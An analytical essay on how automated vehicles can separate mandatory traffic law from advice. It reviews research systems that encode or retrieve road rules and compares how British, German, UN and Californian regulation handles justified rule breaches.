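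When Chang and colleagues then let the ranking below the top group vary between scenarios, the match rose to about 86 per cent. Some of that gain was inevitable, because they scored each ranking on the same answers they had used to choose it. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the standard ranking made it change lane to restore the recommended clearance. Most people preferred it to carry on steadily, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap. A clearance rule that takes account of who closed the gap might work better than a special ranking for such cases.

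The definitions of the rules also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues tested whether the centre of the car, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's result changed for 69 pairs of trajectories. A public consultation that settled only the order of the rules would leave their definitions to engineers.

The same benchmark includes simulated traffic to test which rules a driving program breaks. Chang and colleagues tested a program with handwritten rules and one trained by trial and error, both in ordinary scenarios and in near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. Between 77 and 99 per cent of the simulated runs broke at least one rule, partly because the test searches for failures and the rules cover minor matters as well as collisions. A more useful measure is a score that gives more weight to higher-ranked rules, from 0 for no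 breach to 1 if every rule is broken. Without pedestrians or cyclists, the two programs had similar average scores in ordinary traffic, at 0.127 for the handwritten program and 0.134 for the trained one. In near-accidents the handwritten program scored 0.470 and the trained one 0.252. The share of runs with a breach would not have shown this difference, since both programs broke at least one rule in almost every near-accident.

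The behavior of real vehicles sometimes reveals priorities that few people would choose. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. They also describe a Waymo that swerved out of its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, which fits their ranking.

People have no clear preference on many choices. *DriveJudge* (2026), a study of how to evaluate automated driving, re-examined another collection of human judgements and found many pairs in which both trajectories were reasonable. The researchers labelled a car reasonable when it moved slightly across a double yellow line because a truck had stopped in front of it, but labelled another car unreasonable because it stayed in the opposite lane for too long. They removed the ambiguous pairs to get a cleaner test, which makes sense for a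 company testing its software. A regulator deciding whether lane keeping should outrank clearance would want to keep those pairs, because they show where the public would accept either ranking.

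## Can a machine tell which rules are mandatory?

Before a planner can rank the law above safety advice, somebody has to decide which rules are law. In the Highway Code, the word MUST settles this for most rules. American driving manuals mix law and advice without a consistent marker, and the law itself may be in a state statute, a city regulation or a court ruling. A company that wants to run robotaxis in thirty cities would therefore like software to read all these texts and separate the law from the advice. The vehicle must also work out whether a mandatory rule applies.

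### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a rule banning vehicles from a park has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt", as recounted in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a judge has to use discretion to decide whether a bicycle, a toy car or a tank on a war memorial is one.

Traffic law is more precise than most law, but some of its terms are still vague. In the Netherlands, a yellow light means stop, unless the driver is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A car travelling at 50 km/h that responds in half a second needs 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and 39 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². At 15 metres from the light it can't stop, and at 60 metres it easily can. Between 23 and 39 metres, the answer depends on how hard a driver ought to brake, and an engineer has to choose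 a figure because the rule doesn't give one.

Many exceptions are unwritten, and nobody could list them all in advance. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance entering Hart's park. Read literally, Hart's rule against vehicles in the park keeps the ambulance out, though few people would want that. Dutch law has a general ban on endangering or obstructing traffic, which also works as an unwritten exception to the detailed rules. If obeying a detailed rule would cause a crash, the driver should not obey it.

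Rules also conflict. Dutch drivers must not block a junction, but they must obey a police officer who tells them to stop in the middle of one. The regulations resolve this by giving the officer priority. They also rank temporary signs above permanent ones and apply the lowest of any conflicting speed limits. But legislators miss some conflicts. Software could not have derived from the regulations alone that drivers making a special manoeuvre, such as changing lane or pulling out, must give way to everyone, whatever the ordinary priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court had to decide this in 2002.

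Some American judges have asked language models what legal terms mean. Judge Kevin Newsom, for example, asked ChatGPT about the word "landscaping" in one case. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's and found a moderate correlation at best. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive than small ones to how a question is worded, but can still answer implausibly when they have to choose yes or no. Newer models may well do better, but in Hart's penumbra a model has no settled answer to learn until a court or regulator supplies one.

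### Labelling the Highway Code by hand

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, sorted the rules by hand rather than by machine. They read all 307 rules of the Highway Code and left out those that make no sense for an automated vehicle, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility. They turned the rest into 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The vehicle's software can consult the resulting adviser, but the adviser doesn't control the vehicle.

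Each Prolog rule has a context, either standard driving or an emergency. It also lists what the vehicle must believe about its surroundings and intend to do for the rule to apply, and the actions that follow. Each action is labelled "must" or "should". Rule 226 of the Code, on driving in fog, became two Prolog rules.

| | Rule 226a | Rule 226b |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Standard | Standard |
| Belief | Visibility is seriously reduced | Visibility is clear |
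| Intention | None needed | None needed |
| Actions | Must switch headlights on; should switch fog lights on | Must switch fog lights off |

The vehicle sends the adviser its current situation $s$, and the adviser returns the actions of every rule $r$ that satisfies

$$C_r = C_s,\quad B_r \subseteq B_s,\quad I_r \subseteq I_s$$

where $C$ is the context, $B$ the set of beliefs and $I$ the set of intentions. In other words, the contexts must match, and everything the rule requires must be true of the vehicle. In one test the lookup took about a thousandth of a second. If the sensors miss a stop sign, the matching belief is absent and the adviser never returns the rule.

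Suppose a car drives out of a fog bank with its fog lights on. The adviser returns four actions, all labelled "must": switch off the fog lights, drive with care and attention, show consideration for others, and do not drive dangerously. The car can switch off the fog lights immediately, but the other three instructions are too vague to program directly. The adviser can also mislabel a rule. Under rule 226, drivers "may" use fog lights in fog, which is a permission, but the adviser has no label for permissions and lists fog lights as something the car "should" use.

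Collenette and colleagues tested the adviser in a simple simulation with two kinds of car. One obeyed every recommendation, and the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only those labelled "must". Both stopped at red lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and cut in front of oncoming traffic when it turned right. Collenette and colleagues wrote that it was, strictly speaking, driving legally, but that they would fail it on a driving test.

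The car probably broke the law by turning across the path of oncoming cars, because the adviser's own list includes a mandatory rule to drive with care and consideration. The car did not follow the specific advice about turning right and could not interpret the vague law behind it. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following specific advice can partly substitute for such vague duties.

The adviser does not check whether its recommendations conflict. Collenette and colleagues noticed that the Code ranks police officers above temporary signs, temporary signs above permanent ones, and all of these above everyday rules, but they did not program this ranking into the adviser. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the adviser could return two contradictory instructions, both labelled "must".

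The emergency setting is also too broad. Once a car reports an emergency, every rule coded for standard driving stops applying. Collenette and colleagues justify this by saying most of the Code does not apply in emergencies. But an ordinary car with a sick passenger is not exempt from British speed limits, even if its owner might later plead necessity.

### Writing exceptions in readable English

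Few lawyers can read Prolog, so few can check whether an engineer has translated a rule into it correctly. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) puts the Highway Code's junction rules, 170 to 183, into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program converts into Prolog. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner) develops the idea. In its version, a vehicle at a junction "should give way to a pedestrian" who is crossing or waiting to cross (rule 170), and "must stop behind the line" if it sees a stop sign and a solid white line (rule 171).

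*Mind the Gaps* deals with exceptions after the event. In its simulation, roadside monitors record a potential violation whenever a moving vehicle passes a red light, and another program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission. The validator labels the violation "punishable" for an ordinary car and "mitigated" for an ambulance. Despite that label, the ambulance falls under an exception, because the validator excuses only what its rules already permit. A car that crossed the line to escape a runaway lorry would get a penalty unless somebody had foreseen the case and added it to the rules.

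Sartor and Wyner also try to cover unforeseen cases. Their stop-sign rule exempts emergency vehicles and any vehicle that has a "justification", which the vehicle reports to the validator for review. But the published code accepts any justification, whether the passenger is bleeding or late for a meeting.

A separate piece of code lets a vehicle break a "must" if it has enough penalty tokens, which work like points on a driving licence. A vehicle with 12 tokens may break a rule that carries a penalty of 3, which leaves it with 9 tokens and reduces its willingness to take risks by a quarter. Under this code, a mandatory rule stops only a vehicle with too few tokens. Sartor and Wyner call their implementation a proof of concept, and they intend the vehicle to keep to the rules whenever it detects someone it might hit.

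The readable format is the more useful part of the work, because a lawyer who has never written a program can read one line and see that the exception for justifications is too broad. The same fault would be much harder to find in a neural network.

### Looking up the rules on the road

Cai and colleagues wanted to avoid coding rules by hand, which takes a long time and has to start again in each new region. Their system uses GPT-4o, a language model that also interprets images, and works in five steps:

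1. The model describes the scene from the car's cameras and writes a short search query.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in a library of traffic rules.
3. The model picks out the passages that apply and sorts them into mandatory rules and safety guidelines.
4. It judges whether each available action is "compliant" with the mandatory rules, and whether it is "safe", which requires following the guidelines too.
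5. The system selects the actions that are both compliant and safe.

The library for Boston contained two articles of the city's traffic regulations, twelve sections of Massachusetts law, two chapters of the state driving manual, twelve court cases and ten social norms. The search program converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. It found the paragraphs closest in meaning to the query, then selected the five closest sentences within them.

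Retrieval corrected several of the model's mistakes. Using only general knowledge, the model wrongly rejected a left turn on red from a one-way street onto another one-way street, which Massachusetts allows. It also classed brief, non-emergency driving on the shoulder as legal until retrieval found a Massachusetts court case.

| Test | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
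| 76 judgements of an action in a written scenario | 82% | 100% |
| Choice of action in the 30 written scenarios | 76% | 100% |
| 35 real scenes from Boston and Singapore | Not reported | 32 of 35 |

The system could also apply another country's rules. When Cai and colleagues replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, it correctly rejected a right turn on red, which Boston allows. Each decision took an average of 2 seconds with a full explanation, or 0.67 seconds with only the verdicts and rule numbers. At 30 mph, a car covers 27 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67 seconds. These delays are acceptable for deciding whether to change lane but not for avoiding a child. In a road test on a university campus in Los Angeles, the system ran while a human drove and had no control of the car. Cai and colleagues describe its performance there as robust but give no success rate.

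These early results come from a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, so the system's design and the way Cai and colleagues tested it matter more than its mistakes. They wrote the 30 scenarios after going through Boston's regulations and driving manual, the same kinds of text that the system searched. This gave the system an advantage, but even without it, 76 correct answers out of 76 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 4 per cent.

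The sorting step was also not scored separately. If the model misclassifies a law as advice, its verdict can still be right because the action may break another law. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the system can identify which rules are mandatory.

### Advice that became law

One published example suggests that a machine sometimes cannot tell which rules are mandatory. A car on the main road passes a T-junction at constant speed. The search finds a sentence in the driving handbook that advises even drivers with the legal right of way to make sure that the other driver is yielding. The system concludes that the car is neither compliant nor safe.

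The paper's definitions make an action non-compliant only if it breaks a mandatory rule. The handbook sentence is advice, and it leaves open the possibility that the car has the right of way. The verdict should therefore have been "compliant but not safe", which was the model's output without retrieval. A general legal duty to drive carefully might justify the stricter verdict, but the example cites only the handbook.

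Correcting this one answer would lower the system's score from 100 to 99 per cent and raise the score without retrieval from 82 to 83 per cent. The mistake is still serious, because the sorting step should prevent mistakes of this kind. A planner that ranked law above advice would give this sentence the same force as a red light.

In the system as built, the label makes little difference to what the car does. The car may only take actions that pass both checks, so advice works as a veto, with the drawbacks a veto has on a slip road. The distinction between "compliant" and "safe" helps an engineer reading the explanation, but the car still cannot choose a lawful action that departs slightly from advice.

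The paper also doesn't explain what happens if no action passes. When the route calls for a left turn, the system considers turning left at the current speed, while accelerating or while slowing down. Waiting is not a separate option. If the turn is illegal at that moment, every option fails unless the model interprets slowing down as stopping. A rulebook would select the least bad option, but yes-or-no verdicts can't rank options that all fail.

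The library contains ten social norms, but the model has no label for them. It has to treat a norm such as taking turns at a merge as a law or a safety guideline, or leave it out. Cai and colleagues also chose only norms that break no regulation, so they did not test what the system would do with a custom that does, such as rolling through stop signs.

### From Chinese statutes to driving requirements

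Searching for laws by similar wording can miss the one that matters. In a work zone, for example, a model may retrieve general speed limits instead of the special rules for work zones, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026). To address this, the paper describes laws and traffic scenes with the same tree of 227 tags for things such as T-junctions, road markings and weather.

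They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions and tagged each one. A provision applies if the scene has all of its tags, which is essentially the test that the Highway Code adviser uses. They then trained a short prompt for each tag to help a small language model assign the tags itself. Finally, the model rewrites the provisions that apply as a list of things the vehicle must do and a list of things it must not do.

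Without the trained prompts, the model found nearly all the correct tags, but only about a fifth of the tags it assigned were right. With them, it still found 95 per cent of the correct tags, and about three-quarters of the tags it assigned were right. Jian and colleagues then compared the model's lists of requirements with lists written by people, for 896 combinations of road features drawn from 5,897 recorded scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's lists of required actions scored 0.733 and its lists of forbidden actions 0.772. The best of the other methods scored 0.364 and 0.390.

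That is a large improvement, but the score measures how many words the two lists share. "Yield to pedestrians" and "do not yield to pedestrians" share most of their words, so a score of 0.733 doesn't mean that 73 per cent of the requirements were legally correct. The score is also far too low for a vehicle to rely on the requirements without human review.

Jian and colleagues also used the method to monitor 20 automated vehicles at a national competition in China. The vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. Seventeen vehicles crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. Monitoring may be a better first use for this technology than driving, because a person can review a false alarm before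 anyone acts on it.

The method does not separate law from advice. Jian and colleagues call required actions "mandatory" and forbidden ones "prohibitive", but both are mandatory in the sense of the Highway Code's MUST and MUST NOT. The model identifies requirements partly by words such as "should". This works for Chinese statutes, where the word translated as "shall" or "should" creates a legal duty. If the model were applied to the Highway Code, it would classify hundreds of recommendations as obligations.

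This could already be a problem outside China. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped roads in Chinese and American robotaxi areas, and their sources include American driver handbooks. Unless someone separated the handbooks' advice from the law, some of that advice may now be mapped as a legal requirement. Jian and colleagues also acknowledge that future systems need a way to handle justified breaches.

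### Solid white lines in Prolog

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked a language model to do the kind of translation that Collenette and colleagues had done by hand. They took 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. For example, a driver must not cross a centre line to turn left or to identify a minor offender, but may cross a line that marks the edge of the carriageway. Properly stored cargo may stick out over the line if this does not endanger oncoming traffic and keeping the cargo inside the line would endanger traffic on the right.

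Their prompt guides GPT-4.1 through four stages. The model first identifies who may or may not do what, and under which conditions. Second, it describes the road scene, including facts the rule does not state, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. Third, it writes the rule in Prolog. Finally, it presents the result with a short explanation that a person can check.

With the four-stage prompt, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. With 19 worked examples instead, it got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a controlled form of English. The four-stage prompt got four rules right that the examples with ordinary English got wrong, and the reverse happened for one rule, so the difference between 15 and 12 could easily be chance.

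Some errors concerned the logic of the rules. One rule forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. Every method failed to connect the narrow lane with the ban. The four-stage prompt also failed on a rule stating that crossing the line does not in itself breach the separate ban on overtaking. A vehicle with that mistake in its software might record two offences when only one was committed.

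A correct translation can still be useless to a planner. The model correctly translated a rule that drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", but a car cannot apply it without knowing which cases are exceptional. Zin and colleagues found that the model turned vague phrases into labels such as "safe distance" without giving a number. It also handled time badly, turning an instruction to stop until the light turns green into a permanent ban. It captured many exceptions within single rules but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

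The model sorted rules into obligations, prohibitions and permissions, with no category for advice. That made sense because the court rulings concerned a binding road sign, but this test also does not show whether a model can separate law from advice.

Engineers can also lose the distinction between mandatory rules and other rules after somebody has drawn it. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on simulated data, using parts of the Highway Code. They wrote pass-or-fail checks for speed, following distance and giving way, and rewarded the model for passing them. The overall pass rate rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent. Before this training, the model never slowed down when it had to give way to pedestrians, and the best version afterwards always did.

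But all the checks count equally. Leaving a shorter gap than the Code advises counts against the model as much as failing to slow for a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, which is an offence. The check on giving way also combines a mandatory rule with an advisory one. Drivers MUST give way to pedestrians already on a zebra crossing, and should give way to those waiting at one or crossing a road into which the car is turning.

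### Sorting the rules before the journey

A vehicle does not need to work out which rules are mandatory while it is moving, because a rule's legal status does not change from one junction to the next. A company can label the rules beforehand and store the labels with the map. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each of the Highway Code's 307 rules, the job would take about 51 hours. Collecting the statutes, local regulations and court cases for an American city would take longer, but would still be a small part of the cost of launching a robotaxi service there.

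Language models could prepare a first draft. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a traffic rule as code and another judges whether the code matches the text. They repeat this until the judge accepts the code and it runs. Both models may make the same mistake in interpreting the rule, so a lawyer should still check the result. The work also has to start again in each country. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) reports that models trained on German traffic law gave variable results on Austrian and Irish rules.

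For every rule that the software labels mandatory, it should have to cite the provision that makes a breach an offence or infraction. This simple check would catch many sorting errors. The handbook sentence about the T-junction would fail it, and so would most of the Highway Code's uses of "should". If the software also had to search for a penalty before labelling any rule as advice, the check would help with rules that sound like advice but carry a penalty, such as the ban on driving in bus lanes during their hours of operation.

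An automated vehicle cannot determine from labels prepared in advance whether a queue of cars makes it "necessary" to cross a white line, or whether a yellow light has come too late for it to stop. For these decisions, engineers need numerical criteria that a regulator or court would accept, and a cautious default for cases the criteria don't cover. Each label also needs a date, because a legislature can turn advice into law overnight, and every vehicle in the fleet has to change at the same time.

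## What does the law require of automated vehicles when rules conflict?

Suppose an automated vehicle reaches a red light at two in the morning, and a fault keeps the light red. The vehicle's software correctly labels stopping at a red light as mandatory. After several minutes, a human driver would probably look both ways and drive slowly across, and few people would object.

Whether the vehicle may do the same depends on the country. British law sets a standard that a vehicle must meet before it goes on the road, and regulators deal with individual breaches afterwards. German law requires the vehicle to stop and consult a person. A new United Nations regulation focuses on the evidence manufacturers must produce. California has given its police a way to report a vehicle when there is no driver to ticket.

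### Britain's test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle to drive itself on British roads if it can do so "safely and legally". Section 1 defines "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as travelling "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

The second definition is looser than the ordinary meaning of "legally". A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day and commit one infraction every 10,000 miles would commit ten infractions a day. The Secretary of State could still decide that this risk was acceptably low, since section 1 sets no figure. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because no sensor is perfect and requiring zero infractions would keep every vehicle off the road. But a rate measures only how often a vehicle breaks rules, so a car that speeds once a year because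 it missed a sign has the same rate as one that speeds once a year to save its passenger time.

A vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, had a person been in control. Every exception for human drivers therefore applies to the vehicle too, so crossing a solid white line to pass a parked van or avoid an accident is not an infraction. The defence of necessity probably applies as well, because a court would acquit a driver who had that defence, though only a court could confirm this. Necessity would be little help at the stuck red light, where the passenger is late but nobody is in danger.

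In Britain, the person in the car is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A regulator can impose civil sanctions on the company responsible for the authorised vehicle. Unless a police officer is directing traffic, nobody has the job of deciding on the spot whether a vehicle may pass a particular red light. The company has to decide in advance what its software will do, and the regulator may later disagree with that decision.

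### The draft safety principles

The Act requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles, which could give more detailed guidance. The Department for Transport's consultation of 17 June 2026 contains a draft with ten principles. Under Principle 1, vehicles "should use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code".

That single "should" covers both the red light and the two-second gap, although the Code distinguishes "MUST" from "should". On a literal reading, a car departs from Principle 1 if it runs a red light, but also if another driver cuts in and shrinks its gap to 1.9 seconds. The draft hardly weakens the mandatory rules, because whether a vehicle travels legally is a separate test under the Act. The greater risk is that officials will treat advice as binding. They could avoid this, since they need only have "particular regard" to the principles,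 but a company designing a planner cannot tell from the text how they will treat a short gap.

Principle 1 also has no exception, and other principles can conflict with it. Principle 3 calls for "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm", and Principle 8 for a safe response to instructions from the emergency services. A car that could escape a lorry only by exceeding 30 mph would have to break Principle 1 or Principle 3. The draft numbers its principles but does not rank them. An added clause in Principle 1 would settle this case by allowing a car to break the law when it has no lawful way to avoid an imminent collision.

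Principle 10 is more precise. When companies or officials compare a vehicle with human drivers, or use data from human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Many drivers on British motorways exceed the speed limit, but a company could not use them as its benchmark, which weakens the argument that a vehicle should speed because other drivers do. A vehicle could still follow lawful customs such as merging in turn, because the data should also come from comparable places, and Principle 5 favours behaviour that other road users understand.

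A company applying Principle 10 has to choose between excluding drivers and excluding single manoeuvres from its data, because a driver may keep to the speed limit all day and then drive along a bus lane. If it deletes every manoeuvre that broke a rule, it will also delete the rare cases where a careful driver broke a rule to prevent a crash, which are the most useful examples of how to break a rule well.

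### What people told the government

The Department had already gathered views between June and September 2025. Many respondents described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, including obeying traffic laws and the Highway Code, and the Department based its principles on these answers. It also held six public workshops, where participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard but often found the phrase ambiguous. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

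People disagreed more about how high to set the standard. In their 2022 joint report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission set out three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. In a later government consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the first option and 39 per cent opposed it. Some respondents in 2025 thought the first option too low for a machine that never gets tired. Others feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already save lives, and one warned that an overcautious vehicle might provoke nearby drivers to drive aggressively. The draft keeps the first option.

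The Department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to produce reliable crash statistics, and police records of collisions are incomplete in some areas. These are good reasons not to set a target for crashes, but they apply less to infractions, which are far more common and which the vehicle can record itself. At one infraction per 10,000 miles, a pilot of 20 cars each driving 100 miles a day would produce about 73 a year, which is enough for a rough estimate. The government could therefore put a provisional figure on "acceptably low".

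Explainability, the ability to show why a vehicle acted as it did, is not among the ten principles either. The Department thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with it better. Whichever part covers it, the regulator will need it, because a justified breach and a software error can look identical to a bystander.

### Germany's human supervisor

German law specifies what a vehicle must do when it cannot continue legally. Parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act in 2021 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*). The section requires a vehicle to comply by itself with the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If the vehicle could continue only "by violating road traffic law" (translated by the Library of Congress, 2021), it must put itself into a minimal-risk state.

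At a stuck red light, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The vehicle stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. This is the minimal-risk state.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to its technical supervisor and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor must release a proposed manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger road safety.
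4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

*German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, lists "no remote driving" among the scheme's features, so the supervisor does not steer. The supervisor can sometimes specify a manoeuvre that the vehicle has not proposed, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The vehicle's keeper has to store the time of every release, along with data about unplanned lane changes, swerves and near-accidents. These records give investigators much of the evidence they would need to judge a breach.

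In a memorandum on its bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government gives the example of a traffic light stuck on red. It also describes an obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, where human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round one at a time. The government expected early automated vehicles to struggle in this second situation, partly because they would "supposedly" be breaking the rules.

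That word leaves some doubt about what the supervisor authorises. If going round the obstacle is lawful, the supervisor only confirms that an exception applies. If it is unlawful, the supervisor permits a breach, but nothing in section 1e or section 1f, which sets out the supervisor's duties, makes the manoeuvre lawful after release. It is therefore unclear whether a supervisor can lawfully release a car through a red light.

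The procedure also takes time. If each of 500 vehicles needs help twice a day, and each request takes a minute, supervisors spend about 17 hours a day on them, which two or three people could manage. But requests may arrive together. If a power cut disrupts the traffic lights across a district and 300 vehicles request help from ten supervisors at once, the last vehicle waits half an hour. Many of the vehicles will be standing in a traffic lane with hazard lights on because no safer place is nearby. A vehicle that loses its radio link must also go into the minimal-risk state, and it can't request permission to leave it.

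A vehicle cannot consult a supervisor in the second before a collision, and the memorandum states that it must deal with such sudden problems by itself. To do this, it needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

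If a pedestrian steps out and the vehicle can avoid them only by crossing a solid line, the duty to stop and ask does not apply, because it concerns continuing a journey. The vehicle must obey traffic rules and also avoid harm, and section 1e does not expressly rank the two duties. The most natural reading is that the vehicle may cross the line into an empty lane to save the pedestrian, since the Act puts human life first among the things the system protects, and German law has a general defence of necessity. It would be better if this were explicit in the Act.

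Germany can also prevent some conflicts by restricting where automated vehicles drive. Each vehicle may drive itself only in an approved operating area, which must exclude any places where the vehicle can't follow the traffic rules. The memorandum mentions level crossings without barriers and roads that adjoin farm and forest tracks.

### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards voted for the first international rules on fully automated driving. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation, numbered 185, is still a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

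A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, covers countries that belong to a different agreement, including the United States. It is not directly binding. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law, or to give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

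Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their vehicles comply with traffic rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* refers to "applicable" traffic rules, which differ between countries. China wanted vehicles to follow the same rules as human drivers in whichever country they operate. It developed a compliance test with 398 criteria, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*.

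The regulation itself relies less on such tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports a Japanese official's explanation that the drafts rely more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case than on pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes the performance requirements in the global technical regulation as general and qualitative. A manufacturer could therefore argue in its safety case that its vehicles cross solid lines only in certain emergencies, and officials would have to judge that argument.

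The guidance that accompanies the regulation covers some of the hardest cases. Vehicles must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, which could conflict with obeying traffic rules cautiously. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a clarification that Britain proposed in April 2026. Under the proposal, a vehicle does not violate the requirement merely because others have to adjust their speed when it joins from a slip road, slows for a light or waits to turn. This helps with ordinary driving, but it doesn't settle how long a vehicle can wait at a broken light before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

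Other draft guidance covers instructions from police officers and similar officials to pull over, give way, move out of the way or avoid a road, whether the official uses lights, a siren, a sign or a recorded message. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, the manufacturer may rely on remote staff to respond, or let the official drive the vehicle.

The experts also discussed whether animals should count as "other road users". Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting. The answer could affect which emergencies justify leaving a lane. If a vehicle may cross a solid line only to protect a road user, it could not cross one to avoid hitting a dog unless dogs counted as road users.

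### Notices and emergency zones in California

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver, which they cannot do when a car has no driver. California addressed this in Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The notice then goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits for driverless cars and can suspend them.

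A single notice costs the manufacturer little because it carries no fine, but notices are valuable as a record. Twenty notices for the same illegal turn would point to a fault in the software, whereas twenty tickets to twenty human drivers might point to a badly placed sign. Police also still have discretion, so an officer can decide not to write a notice if a car crosses a double yellow line to avoid a child.

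The same law deals with vehicles that get in the way of firefighters, paramedics and police. Manufacturers must run a telephone line for emergency services and fit each driverless vehicle with a device that lets people at the scene speak to a remote operator. Emergency officials can send an electronic message that marks out an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it.

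Leaving the area can itself require a car to break a traffic rule. Suppose a car is on a one-way street inside the area, a fire engine blocks the exit, and the only way out is to reverse against the permitted direction. A message sent to the whole fleet with an instruction to leave doesn't include whether the street behind that car is clear. An officer standing beside the car can see whether it is, so the safer design is for the car to stay still until it receives an instruction from the officer or from a remote operator in contact with the officer.

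### Regulators, road authorities or manufacturers?

National regulators have the best claim to set general exceptions, because they answer to elected ministers and a single rule lets the public compare companies fairly. The United Nations body behind Regulation 185 similarly argues that common international requirements keep national approaches from diverging. But a national regulator can't know when a particular traffic light has failed.

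The local road authority may know, and it can repair the light, repaint a line or close a street. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, while authorities under state law approve most operating areas. This gives local officials some control over where a vehicle faces difficult rules. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that extending an area to neighbouring streets should not count as a new approval each time. That is fair if the new streets resemble the old ones, but not if they include the area's first level crossing.

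Letting councils control driving behaviour itself would be harder to manage. If each council decided how far a car could cross a solid line, a car might change its behaviour several times on one journey, and other drivers could not predict it. Councils are better placed to decide which rules apply on a street than how strictly vehicles should obey them.

Manufacturers know most about what their vehicles can detect, and the safety case lets them propose the criteria by which officials will judge them. But they also profit from shorter journeys. If an authority accepts wording that allows departures from traffic rules "where appropriate", the manufacturer in practice decides when a departure is appropriate. The authority should instead require a list of every rule the software may break, with the triggers and limits for each breach.

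Cross-border approval complicates this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle. Britain replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. That authority may know little about the receiving country's road rules, so the receiving country needs some way to check how the vehicle handles them.

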